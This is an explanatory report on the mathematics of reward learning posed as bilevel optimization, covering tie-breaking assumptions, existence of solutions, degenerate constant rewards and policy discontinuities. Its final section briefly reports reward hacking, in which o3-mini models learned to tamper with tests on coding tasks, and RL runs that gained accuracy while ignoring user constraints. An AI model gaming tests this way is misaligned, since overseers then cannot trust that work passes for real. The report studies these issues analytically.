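# When reward learning that anticipates policy optimization is mathematically ill-posed

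## Reward learning as a two-level optimization problem

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score, the reward, as it can. In a board game, the rules supply the reward. For most other tasks, someone has to write it down or estimate it. Reward learning methods do this from data, from human judgments or by automated search. Some of them choose a reward by predicting which behavior an optimizer will produce from it, which nests one optimization problem inside another. Economists and operations researchers have studied nested problems since the 1930s. Their theory describes when such a problem has no solution, when it has several solutions of very unequal quality, and when its solution jumps after a tiny change in the data.

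### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. It also has a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. The expected return of a policy is its average discounted total of rewards,

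J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the average runs over the randomness in the policy and in the environment. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Language models fit this scheme with the prompt as the state and the response as the action, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Many methods simplify further by treating each prompt as a separate one-step decision, so the return is the reward of the response.

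*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives two reasons why it is hard to write a good reward by hand. Extra terms that help a robot learn quickly can pull its behavior away from what the designer intended. Rewarding only task completion avoids this, but that reward can be so sparse that the robot learns almost nothing.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

One way around the difficulty is to ask people which of two behaviors they prefer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of a simulated agent and picks the better one, or marks them as equally good. If the person cannot compare them, the pair is discarded. With language models, the annotator compares two responses to the same prompt, which is often much easier than writing an ideal response.

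To turn comparisons into a reward, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For clips, r(A) is the sum of the rewards along the clip. Equal rewards give each option a probability of one half, and a difference of 0.3 gives the option with the higher reward about 57 percent. Chess ratings work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who wins. Fitting the reward means choosing the parameters that maximize the probability of the choices people made. In practice, the reward model is often a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

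The comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change any of the probabilities, so the absolute level of a learned reward has no meaning, as Liu and colleagues stress.

### Fitting the reward first, or anticipating the policy

In the ordinary two-stage pipeline, engineers fit a reward model to a dataset of comparisons, freeze it, and then train a policy to score well on it. The policy's training objective usually subtracts a penalty τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model before policy training, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all use this two-stage scheme, according to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026).

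The first stage does not depend on the later policy, so choosing the reward is an ordinary estimation problem. Noisy labels and limited data can make it harder, but a tie between two policies cannot affect it. Ties matter only afterwards, when the optimizer has to return one of the tied policies.

Many teams repeatedly train a policy, collect comparisons of its behavior and refit the reward. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) object in *PARL* that each refit treats the comparisons as fixed data, although a different reward would have led to a different policy and so to different comparisons. Their method includes this dependence in the objective. The gradient used to adjust the reward therefore has a term, absent from the usual refit, for how the optimal policy changes with the reward parameters. On simulated robotics tasks, they report needing up to 63 percent fewer samples.

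Chakraborty and colleagues provide decent evidence that anticipating policy optimization can help. But they restrict their analysis to problems in which each reward has exactly one optimal policy, which MDPs don't guarantee in general, so we can infer little from their work about the cases that concern the theory here.

### The two-level form

Write x for the parameters of the reward and r_x for the reward they define. The response set S(x) contains every policy that is optimal under r_x. The designer has a loss f(x, π), which may depend on the reward parameters directly as well as on the policy. Anticipating the policy then means solving

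minimize f(x, π) over x and π, subject to π ∈ S(x).

The designer chooses x at the upper level, and the policy optimizer maximizes expected return under r_x at the lower level. This structure is called bilevel optimization. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) uses it for several seemingly unrelated tasks, two of which matter most here.

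In preference learning, f is the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of trajectory segments that the policy π generates. The parameters x determine the predicted preference for each pair and, through π, which pairs are generated. A reward can therefore in principle lower the loss by leading the policy toward behavior whose comparisons are easy to predict, without describing human preferences any better elsewhere. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) extends this construction to a lower level with a learned safety constraint, so the reward and safety models are both fitted to behavior they have induced.

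In reward shaping, the designer knows the true reward, but it is hard to learn from, so the designer adds hints. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), the policy maximizes the true reward plus a hint multiplied by an adjustable weight that can vary by state and action. The upper level tunes the weights so that the resulting policy does well on the true reward alone. A hint that encodes a human mistake can then receive a small or negative weight.

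With a perfect lower-level optimizer, however, this shaping problem is trivial, because setting every weight to zero yields a policy that is optimal for the true reward. Shaping helps because real optimizers stop early or get stuck. The safety-constraint paper explicitly notes that when the upper level evaluates the policy returned by a finite training run, changing x can improve the result even if the exact optimum does not change. A designer might therefore anticipate either the set S(x) of exactly optimal policies or the output of a particular training run. The classical theory concerns S(x), and how well its conclusions carry over to approximate optimizers is a separate question.

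The idea of judging a reward by the behavior it produces predates all of these papers. According to the history in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Satinder Singh and colleagues distinguished in 2009 between the reward an agent maximizes and the "fitness" the designer cares about, which scores the trained agent. They searched exhaustively for the best reward among tables that assigned values to combinations of features such as hunger and thirst. A year later, Jonathan Sorg and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with gradient ascent on the reward parameters. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the later work on shaping weights and learned intrinsic rewards in the same line of research.

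Today a language model often proposes the candidate rewards. In Eureka, the model writes reward code, a standard algorithm trains a policy on each candidate, and the results guide the next round of code. During one run on a simulated button-pressing task, eight candidate rewards produced policies with success rates from 0 to 89 percent. Eureka approaches the two-level problem by trial and error, without a formula for how the policy depends on the reward. The approach also inherits any flaw in the designer's measure of success. On the walking and crawling tasks of a humanoid-robot benchmark, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The mathematics of two-level problems cannot correct such a flaw, because it takes f as given and addresses only whether minimizing f makes sense.

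Some papers reverse the levels. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) puts the policy at the upper level and the reward model at the lower level, because in repeated training the policy generates the data on which engineers refit the reward. It assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so each policy has exactly one best-fitting reward model. That assumption is not available when the policy is at the lower level. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), S(x) may contain more than one policy, so the upper-level objective is defined only after an added rule selects one.

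### Where the theory comes from

Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, traces the subject to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modified Antoine Augustin Cournot's model of two firms that sell the same good. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses its best output given the other's. Stackelberg let one firm, the leader, predict how the other, the follower, would respond to any output the leader chose. If the price falls linearly with total output, predicting the response raises the leader's profit by one eighth and cuts the follower's by about 44 percent. A reward designer who predicts the policy is in the leader's position, though the policy optimizer doesn't necessarily lose as a result.

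In the early 1970s the operations researchers Jerome Bracken and James McGill turned the idea into a general class of optimization problems, with applications in defense, production and marketing. Later work extended the lower level from one agent's optimization to equilibria, such as the traffic pattern that forms when every driver picks the quickest route, or the prices at which a market clears. Optimization problems whose constraints include the solution of another optimization or equilibrium problem are called mathematical programs with equilibrium constraints, or MPECs.

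The standard way to write such a constraint is a variational inequality. Wang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization*, states it as follows: a response y from the permitted set C(x) solves the lower level if

(v − y)ᵀ F(x, y) ≥ 0 for every v in C(x).

When F is the gradient of a loss that the lower level minimizes, the inequality means that no small step from y toward another permitted point v reduces the loss to first order. For a policy, the loss is minus the expected return, and C(x) is the set of valid action probabilities. In a one-step decision, the return is linear in those probabilities, so a policy satisfies the inequality exactly when it is optimal. With several steps, the return is no longer concave in the policy, so the equivalence needs a separate argument.

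Wang attributes the difficulty of MPECs to the set of permitted pairs (x, y), those in which y is a response to x. This set is usually not convex, even when the lower-level problem is convex for each fixed x, so a straight line between two permitted pairs can leave the set. The set may also not be closed, meaning that a sequence of permitted pairs can converge to a pair that is not permitted. In that case, the usual proof that a minimum exists does not apply, because it requires a closed set.

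Salas calls the two-level problem "ill-posed" whenever a choice of x admits several optimal responses, because the problem does not specify which response the leader will face. This report uses the term more broadly, for any of three failures. A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, as when the designer can bring the loss arbitrarily close to some value but never reach it. It is also ill-posed if it has many solutions of very different quality, so that two teams could solve it correctly and get policies that the designer would rate very differently. Finally, it is ill-posed if small changes in the data can change the solution abruptly, as when a few more comparisons in the preference dataset lead to a very different reward and very different behavior. A problem can have more than one of these failures, and fixing one may not fix the others.

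### Temperature

So far the lower level has returned exactly optimal policies, which switch abruptly when a different action becomes the best. Many reinforcement learning methods soften the switch by adding a bonus for randomness to the return. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the policy, where τ is called the temperature. Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and largest for one that chooses uniformly among all actions.

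Take a one-step choice between actions a and b with rewards r_a and r_b, and let p be the probability of a. The policy optimizer now maximizes

p r_a + (1 − p) r_b + τ [ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives r_a − r_b = τ log(p / (1 − p)), and solving for p gives the softmax policy

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)/τ)).

Suppose the reward for a is higher by 0.1. The policy picks a with probability 0.52 at τ = 1, with probability 0.73 at τ = 0.1, and almost always at τ = 0.01. If the rewards are equal, p is one half at every positive temperature. The formula at τ = 1 is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a policy at that temperature picks an action as often as the fitted model predicts people will prefer it. At temperature zero, the policy always picks the preferred action, even if only a slight majority prefers it.

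*Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) uses the version for longer tasks, which replaces each action's immediate reward with its expected future return. A KL penalty works similarly but pulls the policy toward a reference policy instead of toward uniform choice.

### The two-action example

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. A policy chooses between careful work, which has a learned reward of 0, and a shortcut, which has a learned reward of 0.3. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.3 means that annotators chose the shortcut in about 57 percent of comparisons, perhaps because its defects were hard to spot.

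The designer wants careful work and may add a bonus x, anywhere from 0 to 1, to its reward. Let p be the probability that the policy works carefully. Its expected return is

p x + (1 − p) 0.3,

and the designer's loss is

f(x, p) = 0.5x + (1 − p).

The term 1 − p is the probability of the shortcut. The term 0.5x penalizes the designer for the size of the bonus, whether or not the policy earns it. This can be seen as a penalty for departing from the reward that the comparisons support.

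The example is a simple case of a model from *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026). In that model, a leader adds "side payments" to the rewards of several followers, each solving an MDP, and the leader's objective subtracts a weighted cost of the payments. The example has one follower, one state and a weight of 0.5.

At temperature zero the response set follows directly from the expected return:

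- if x < 0.3, the policy takes the shortcut, so p = 0;
- if x > 0.3, the policy works carefully, so p = 1;
- if x = 0.3, both actions earn the same, and every p from 0 to 1 is optimal.

When p is plotted against x, the permitted pairs form a step that is flat up to x = 0.3, rises vertically there, and is flat again afterward. Salas uses a problem with the same shape, in which the response switches from 0 to 1 as x passes zero, to show that the leader's objective is not a function at the switching point. The same is true here at x = 0.3, because the designer's loss depends on p, and neither the reward nor the requirement that the policy be optimal determines p at that point.

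## Deciding which optimal policy the designer may assume

At x = 0.3, the designer's loss in the two-action example can be anything from 0.15 to 1.15, depending on which of the tied policies the optimizer returns. The designer needs an assumption about ties to compare this reward with others. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) explains that authors often put quotation marks around the "min" when they have not yet made such an assumption.

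### Favorable and unfavorable ties

The literature has two standard assumptions. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, express each as a value function, which gives every reward a single loss:

φ_o(x) = the smallest f(x, π) among the policies in S(x),

φ_p(x) = the largest f(x, π) among the policies in S(x).

The optimistic problem minimizes φ_o over x, and the pessimistic problem minimizes φ_p. The two functions agree wherever the reward has only one optimal policy. In the two-action example they differ at a single point:

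| Bonus | Optimistic loss φ_o | Pessimistic loss φ_p |
|---|---|---|
| x < 0.3 | 0.5x + 1 | 0.5x + 1 |
| x = 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| x > 0.3 | 0.5x | 0.5x |

The optimistic optimum is x = 0.3, with a loss of 0.15. The pessimistic problem has no solution because the designer can get arbitrarily close to a loss of 0.15 but never reach it. A bonus of 0.31 gives a loss of 0.155 and a bonus of 0.301 gives 0.1505, but there is no smallest bonus above 0.3, and at 0.3 itself the unfavorable response gives a loss of 1.15.

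In practice the designer can set the bonus slightly above 0.3. Raising it to 0.31 increases the loss by 0.005 and removes the risk of a loss more than seven times as high. If the bonus had to be a multiple of 0.1, the pessimistic problem would have a solution, x = 0.4, with a loss of 0.2.

The two-level problem in the previous section minimized f over x and π together. That form is optimistic because it lets the designer pick any policy in S(x). Shen and colleagues write both preference learning and reward shaping this way. Anyone who does so assumes that ties between optimal policies are broken in the designer's favor, even if they don't say so.

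Game theorists usually make the same assumption, that a follower with several optimal responses chooses the one the leader prefers. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, give the standard defense that the leader can often enforce this choice by changing its strategy infinitesimally. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, regard the assumption as wishful thinking when several followers could settle on different equilibria. They accept it more readily for a single follower, who loses nothing by choosing the response the leader prefers.

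Although a policy optimizer is a single follower, the argument from favors does not apply to it. An indifferent business partner may know what the leader wants and have reasons to oblige, but a standard policy optimizer computes its updates from r_x alone, without using f. The remaining argument, from small changes, does work for reward design under some conditions.

### When a solution exists

Optimistic problems have a solution under fairly mild conditions. Bolte and colleagues prove that φ_o is lower semicontinuous if f and the lower-level objective are continuous and the set of possible responses is compact (closed and bounded, for the problems here). Lower semicontinuity means the value at a point never exceeds the limit of the values along any sequence approaching it. This guarantees that φ_o attains its minimum on any compact set of x.

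For the proof, let rewards x_k converge to x, and let π_k be the most favorable optimal policy for x_k. By compactness, some subsequence of the π_k converges to a policy π, and by continuity π is optimal under x. So φ_o(x) is at most f(x, π), which is the limit of the losses along the subsequence. The pessimistic function φ_p has the opposite property and can jump up at the point where the minimum should be, as it does at 0.3.

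In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, the policies form a compact set and the return is continuous. The conditions therefore hold if r_x and f are continuous and x ranges over a compact set. They can fail for policy networks, because a softmax output with finite weights gives every action a positive probability and so can approach p = 1 but never reach it. At temperature zero, no such policy is optimal in the two-action example unless x = 0.3, when all of them are optimal. This makes x = 0.3 the only permitted reward, and even the optimistic problem has no solution, because 0.15 + (1 − p) approaches 0.15 as p approaches 1 but never reaches it.

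*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) states a sufficient condition for the pessimistic problem to have a solution. Besides smoothness and compactness, it requires the response set to be lower semicontinuous, meaning that for every sequence of rewards x_k approaching x, each optimal policy at x is a limit of policies that are optimal at x_k. This fails at x = 0.3 because the shortcut is optimal there, but careful work is the only optimal policy at every larger bonus. In a finite MDP without regularization, the condition fails at every tie that an arbitrarily small change in reward can break. A pessimistic solution may still exist in these cases, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

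*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) guarantees a solution in MDPs another way. Its designer wants to keep an agent from taking forbidden actions while changing the original reward as little as possible and preserving good performance on it. The designer assumes the worst case over all deterministic policies whose return is less than ε below the best, for some fixed positive ε. A solution then exists whenever at least one policy is admissible. With ε = 0.05 in the two-action example, the shortcut is a possible response for every x below 0.35 but not at 0.35 itself. The smallest safe bonus is now 0.35, and its loss is 0.175.

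Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest such change to the reward is NP-hard, for approximation factors that grow almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. This result does not apply when actions don't affect later states, as in one-step decisions.

*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) points out that pessimistic problems are difficult in general because they have three nested levels. The designer minimizes over rewards, an imagined adversary picks the worst of the tied responses, and those responses must solve the lower-level problem. This may help explain why researchers have studied the pessimistic version less.

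### When a small change secures the favorable policy

The designer can solve the optimistic problem and then adjust the reward slightly to break the tie, which works if the favorable response is "inducible". *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) defines a response as inducible if it is the follower's only best response, or the limit of unique best responses to nearby choices by the leader. Careful work is inducible at x = 0.3 because it is the unique best response to every larger bonus.

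If the designer may not offer more than 0.3, this is no longer true. The optimistic problem still has its optimum at x = 0.3, with a loss of 0.15, but every smaller bonus produces the shortcut. A designer who cannot count on a favorable tie does best by offering no bonus, which gives a loss of 1.

Randomized behavior causes a similar problem. Sinha constructs a game in which the leader wants the follower to choose each of two actions half the time, but the follower does so only at a tie. The two-action example has the same difficulty if the designer wants careful work on half of the tasks, with loss 0.5x + |p − 0.5|. The optimistic optimum is x = 0.3 and p = 0.5, with a loss of 0.15. Adjusting the bonus slightly does not help, because every bonus other than 0.3 gives p = 0 or p = 1. The best loss the designer can rely on is therefore 0.5, at x = 0.

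A flexible reward class removes the difficulty for deterministic policies. If a deterministic policy π is optimal under r, possibly in a tie, the designer can add a small bonus δ to the reward for the action π takes in each state. This policy then collects an extra δ at every step, for a discounted total of δ / (1 − γ). Any policy that sometimes acts differently in a state it reaches collects less of this bonus, so π now strictly beats it. If f is continuous, a small enough δ leaves the designer almost no worse off.

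The argument works only if the reward class contains such changes, and a class built from a few hand-picked features may not contain them. The most favorable tied policy must also be deterministic. When f is minus the expected return under another reward, some deterministic policy is always among the most favorable, because randomizing among tied policies only averages their returns. When f is a preference loss on pairs that the policy itself generates, a randomized policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one, and the argument then fails.

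### The constant reward

Optimism is most harmful when the designer's loss f depends only on the policy. If the lower level also has no regularization and some x₀ makes the reward constant across all states and actions, then x₀ solves the optimistic problem.

To see why, note that every policy has the same return under this reward:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

Every policy is therefore optimal, and S(x₀) contains all of them. The optimistic loss φ_o(x₀) is the smallest loss that any policy can achieve, so no other reward can do better. (If episodes can end early, a nonzero constant favors longer or shorter episodes, and the argument needs c = 0.)

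Under this solution, every policy has the same return, so the gradient of the return is zero everywhere and an optimizer cannot use it to improve a policy. The loss is low only because the joint minimization over x and π finds a good policy directly, without using the reward.

The reward-shaping formulation of Shen and colleagues meets the condition on f, where f is minus the return under the original reward. Their general framework also allows τ = 0. If τ = 0 and the adjustable rewards include a constant, that constant solves the optimistic problem, as does the original reward if the class contains it. The pessimistic problem assigns the constant reward the loss of the worst possible policy, but the original reward keeps the minimum loss because all of its optimal policies perform equally well on the task. In this case the pessimistic problem has a sensible solution.

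Adding a penalty on the reward to the designer's loss does not necessarily remove the degeneracy. In the two-action example, the loss includes a penalty of 0.5x, but the reward is still constant at the optimistic optimum, where both actions have reward 0.3. Without the penalty, every x from 0.3 upward would be an optimistic solution. The penalty selects x = 0.3, the only one of these values that gives the optimizer no reason to prefer either action.

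Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell encountered a closely related problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behavior by assuming the behavior is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always fits the observed behavior because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward, but rewards arbitrarily close to zero still qualify, because dividing a reward by a million leaves its optimal policies unchanged.

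Ng and Russell therefore look for a reward that separates the observed policy as much as possible from the alternatives. A reward designer can apply the same idea by requiring the intended policy to outperform the alternatives by a fixed margin. In the two-action example, a margin of 0.05 again gives x = 0.35.

Regularization also changes which policies are optimal, since with an entropy bonus only the uniform policy is optimal for a constant reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses entropy regularization to resolve the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning.

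### Preference learning on the policy's own behavior

A preference loss depends on the reward directly, so the proof above does not cover it. It can still go wrong if the policy generates the pairs being compared. The following example is this report's own calculation.

There are two trajectories, A and B, and people prefer A with probability 0.9. Let x be the reward of A minus the reward of B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, because σ(2.2) is about 0.9. The policy produces A with probability q = σ(x/τ), and each comparison uses two independent draws from it. A pair with one A and one B has the expected loss

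c(x) = −0.9 log σ(x) − 0.1 log σ(−x).

When both draws are the same, the model predicts a probability of one half whatever the reward, at a cost of log 2, or about 0.693. Mixed pairs occur with probability 2q(1 − q), so the designer's loss is

L(x) = log 2 − 2q(1 − q) [log 2 − c(x)].

If x is not zero, the policy almost always produces the same trajectory twice as τ goes to zero, so the factor 2q(1 − q) vanishes. If x is zero, the bracket vanishes instead. Every reward therefore has a loss of log 2 in the limit, including rewards that rank B above A.

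At positive temperatures there is a best gap, but it is too small:

| Temperature τ | Best gap x | Predicted preference for A | Policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 54% | 82% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 90% | 55% |

At τ = 1, the correct gap of 2.2 gives a loss of 0.627, while a gap of 1.1 gives 0.582. The correct reward makes the policy choose A so often that only 18 percent of the pairs are mixed, compared with 37 percent under the weaker reward. The weaker reward predicts each mixed pair less accurately, but the loss on these pairs is still below log 2, so having more of them lowers the average. For small τ the best gap is about 1.5τ, so the learned reward approaches a constant as the policy approaches exact optimality.

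Holding the sampling distribution fixed removes the error. If mixed pairs make up any fixed positive share of the data, the fit depends only on c(x). Its derivative is σ(x) − 0.9, which is zero at x = ln 9, so the fit recovers 2.2 at every temperature. Repeatedly refitting the reward on fresh pairs from the latest policy gives the same answer, as long as each fit treats its pairs as fixed. Shen and colleagues compare their preference formulation with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They note that in a one-step problem with a KL penalty, the two losses differ only in that DPO uses a fixed dataset and theirs samples from the policy. In the two-trajectory example, that difference alone changes the answer from 2.2 to 1.1.

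Discarding identical pairs would also fix this example at any positive temperature. With three or more trajectories, it would not be enough in general, because the proportions of the remaining pairs would still depend on x.

There is still a good case for anticipating the policy. One reason is that the reward class may contain no accurate reward. Suppose people like medium-length answers best, then short ones, then long ones, but the reward can only be x times the length. If the dataset mostly compares short answers with medium ones, the fitted x is positive and the optimizer produces long answers, the worst option. A designer who predicts this can choose a negative x and get short answers. (An optimistic designer who judges only the resulting policy would choose x = 0, which makes every length tie, and count on medium answers.)

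Labels are also scarce. Comparing behavior that no trained policy will produce uses annotators' time on errors that may never matter. Chakraborty and colleagues report sample savings consistent with this. A reasonable compromise is to use the predicted policy to choose which pairs people label, then hold those pairs fixed while fitting the reward, so that fitting cannot lower the loss by changing the data.

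### How the algorithm breaks ties

In practice, a training run returns whichever tied policy the algorithm reaches. In the two-action example, the derivative of the expected return with respect to p is x − 0.3. At x = 0.3 it is zero, so exact gradient ascent leaves the policy unchanged. If every run starts from p = 0.5, the designer's loss is 0.65. If each run starts from the previous run's converged policy, the loss is about 0.15 when the previous bonus was above 0.3 and about 1.15 when it was below 0.3.

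In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) call these procedures cold start and warm start. They argue that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic solution describes what the most common algorithms find. For a convex quadratic lower level, cold-started gradient descent converges to the optimal solution closest to its starting point. Warm start stays close to earlier solutions. If the lower level is strongly convex, it has only one solution, so the two procedures agree when each run continues to convergence.

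The experiments used dataset distillation, in which the upper level designs a tiny synthetic dataset and the lower level trains a classifier on it. The upper-level loss is the classifier's error on the original data. In one experiment, the original data formed two concentric rings, and the synthetic dataset had only one point per class. With warm start, the two points moved during training and traced out the boundary between the rings. The classifier retained what it had learned along the whole path and did nearly as well as one trained on the original data. New classifiers trained on the final pair of points or on earlier pairs did poorly.

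The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits:

| Procedure | Accuracy with 1 synthetic image | Accuracy with 10 synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Warm start, then retraining from scratch | 12.9% | 17.1% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10 percent of the time. The warm-started classifier had clearly learned the task, but a new classifier could not learn it from the synthetic images. Vicol and colleagues found the same collapse when the upper level tuned a data-augmentation network. They also describe an exception from 2016, in which Luketina and colleagues tuned regularization strengths and noise levels and got better results by retraining from scratch.

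Later work suggests that ties are only part of the explanation. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023) finds that warm start can put nearly all the weight on a few training examples and give poor solutions, and its analysis does not require several lower-level optima. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited*, studied methods that adjust the connections of a graph while training a neural network on it. When they froze the graph but kept the training schedule, they still got 78 to 101 percent of the full method's improvement on three traffic-flow datasets and 37 to 44 percent on two node-classification datasets. El Khoury, Vaiter and Pauwels (2026), however, in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, report a bias that depends on the initialization and can improve overall performance.

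All of these experiments concern supervised learning, so they give little evidence about how large the effect would be in reinforcement learning. But the mechanism can easily arise there. Suppose a softmax policy in the two-action example has reached p = 0.99 under a large bonus, and the designer then lowers the bonus to 0.2. The gradient with respect to the policy's score for careful work is p(1 − p)(x − 0.3), or about −0.001. After 100 steps of size 1, p is still about 0.99 and the measured loss is 0.11. No reward can achieve a loss below 0.15 with an optimal policy, so the warm-started run appears to have beaten the true optimum. A new policy trained to convergence with the same bonus would learn the shortcut and have a loss of 1.1.

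## Checking whether a small change of reward makes the objective jump

Under either assumption about ties, the designer's loss in the two-action example falls from 1.15 just below x = 0.3 to 0.15 just above it. The gradient does not show this jump, because it is 0.5 on both sides. Gradient descent from x = 0.2 lowers the bonus to 0 and ends with a loss of 1, although a bonus of 0.31 would give 0.155. From x = 0.6, the loss falls steadily until a step takes the bonus below 0.3, and then the loss rises by almost 1.

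*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) traces how a change in reward affects the optimal values, then the set of optimal actions, and finally the policy that the optimizer returns, to find where such jumps can occur. The optimal values always change gradually, but the policy may jump.

### From reward to policy

Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

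Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. Suppose two rewards differ by at most δ for every state and action, and let D be the largest difference between their optimal values. The reward term contributes at most δ to D. The second term contributes at most γD, because a maximum cannot change by more than the numbers it is taken over. So D ≤ δ + γD, which gives

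D ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

The optimal values are Lipschitz continuous in the reward with constant 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the constant is 100, so an error of 0.01 in the reward can shift the values by up to 1. For example, adding 0.01 to every reward raises every optimal value by 1 but doesn't change the ranking of actions.

By Berge's maximum theorem, if the values are continuous and the set of available actions is compact, the set of optimal actions is upper hemicontinuous. This means that when rewards r_k converge to r, and actions a_k that are optimal under r_k converge to an action a, then a is optimal under r. The proof takes limits in the inequality Q_k(s, a_k) ≥ Q_k(s, b) for every action b, much like the existence proof for optimistic problems. A clearly inferior action therefore cannot become optimal after a tiny change in reward. But an optimal action can stop being optimal, as the shortcut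 does when the bonus rises above 0.3.

Xu points out that the compactness and continuity conditions hold automatically for a language model, even when the reward is always either 0 or 1, because the model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length.

The last step is to choose a policy from the optimal set. If each state has a single best action for all rewards near r, the policy varies continuously there. With finitely many actions, a small enough change in reward does not change the policy. But if finitely many actions tie for best in some state, Xu proves that every rule for picking one of them has a jump at r.

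Xu's proof starts from the values instead of the reward. Take a tied action that the rule did not pick and raise its optimal value by a small ε. Then solve the Bellman equation for the reward that would produce these new values:

r_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q_ε(s′, a′) ].

This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet the raised action is now the only optimal one in its state. As ε goes to 0, the rewards converge to r, but the policy does not converge to the one the rule picked at r.

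Randomizing evenly over the tied actions doesn't help. With m tied actions, a tiny change in reward can make any one of them the only optimal action, which shifts (m − 1)/m of the probability to that action. That is half the probability for two actions and 90 percent for ten.

The theorem has two limits that matter for reward learning. First, it requires the reward class to contain something like r_ε, and some classes don't. For example, if two actions have identical features, they tie under every x. Second, a jump in the policy doesn't always make the designer's loss jump. A language model may switch abruptly between two wordings of the same answer, and the designer may not care which it uses.

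### Evidence from language models

Xu also ran experiments with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a large model that handles text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, and a separate reward model scored each category. Xu compared three trained models:

- Model 1 was the baseline.
- Model 2 had the same data and mixture, but a slightly modified safety reward model.
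- Model 3 had the same reward models as Model 1, but without about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

Both changes led to large differences from Model 1 on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training distribution.

This is some evidence that small choices in reinforcement learning can matter a lot, but it is weak evidence for a discontinuity. Xu calls the change to the safety reward model slight without measuring it, so we can't compare its size with the size of the effect. Each condition had only one model, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the difference, though Xu reports that two training frameworks gave comparable results, which suggests this variation was not huge. Training also included a KL penalty with weight 0.001, and any positive weight rules out true jumps in the optimal policy, as the next section explains.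 A better test would shrink the change in reward step by step, with several runs at each size, to check whether the change in behavior shrinks too.

The rest of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other people's experiments. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to tamper with the tests on coding tasks, and the rate of cheating attempts reached nearly 80 percent. In another, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on math problems from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. In both cases the reward left out something people wanted. A policy that responded smoothly to the reward would have the same problem, so we can't infer from these results whether the response jumps.

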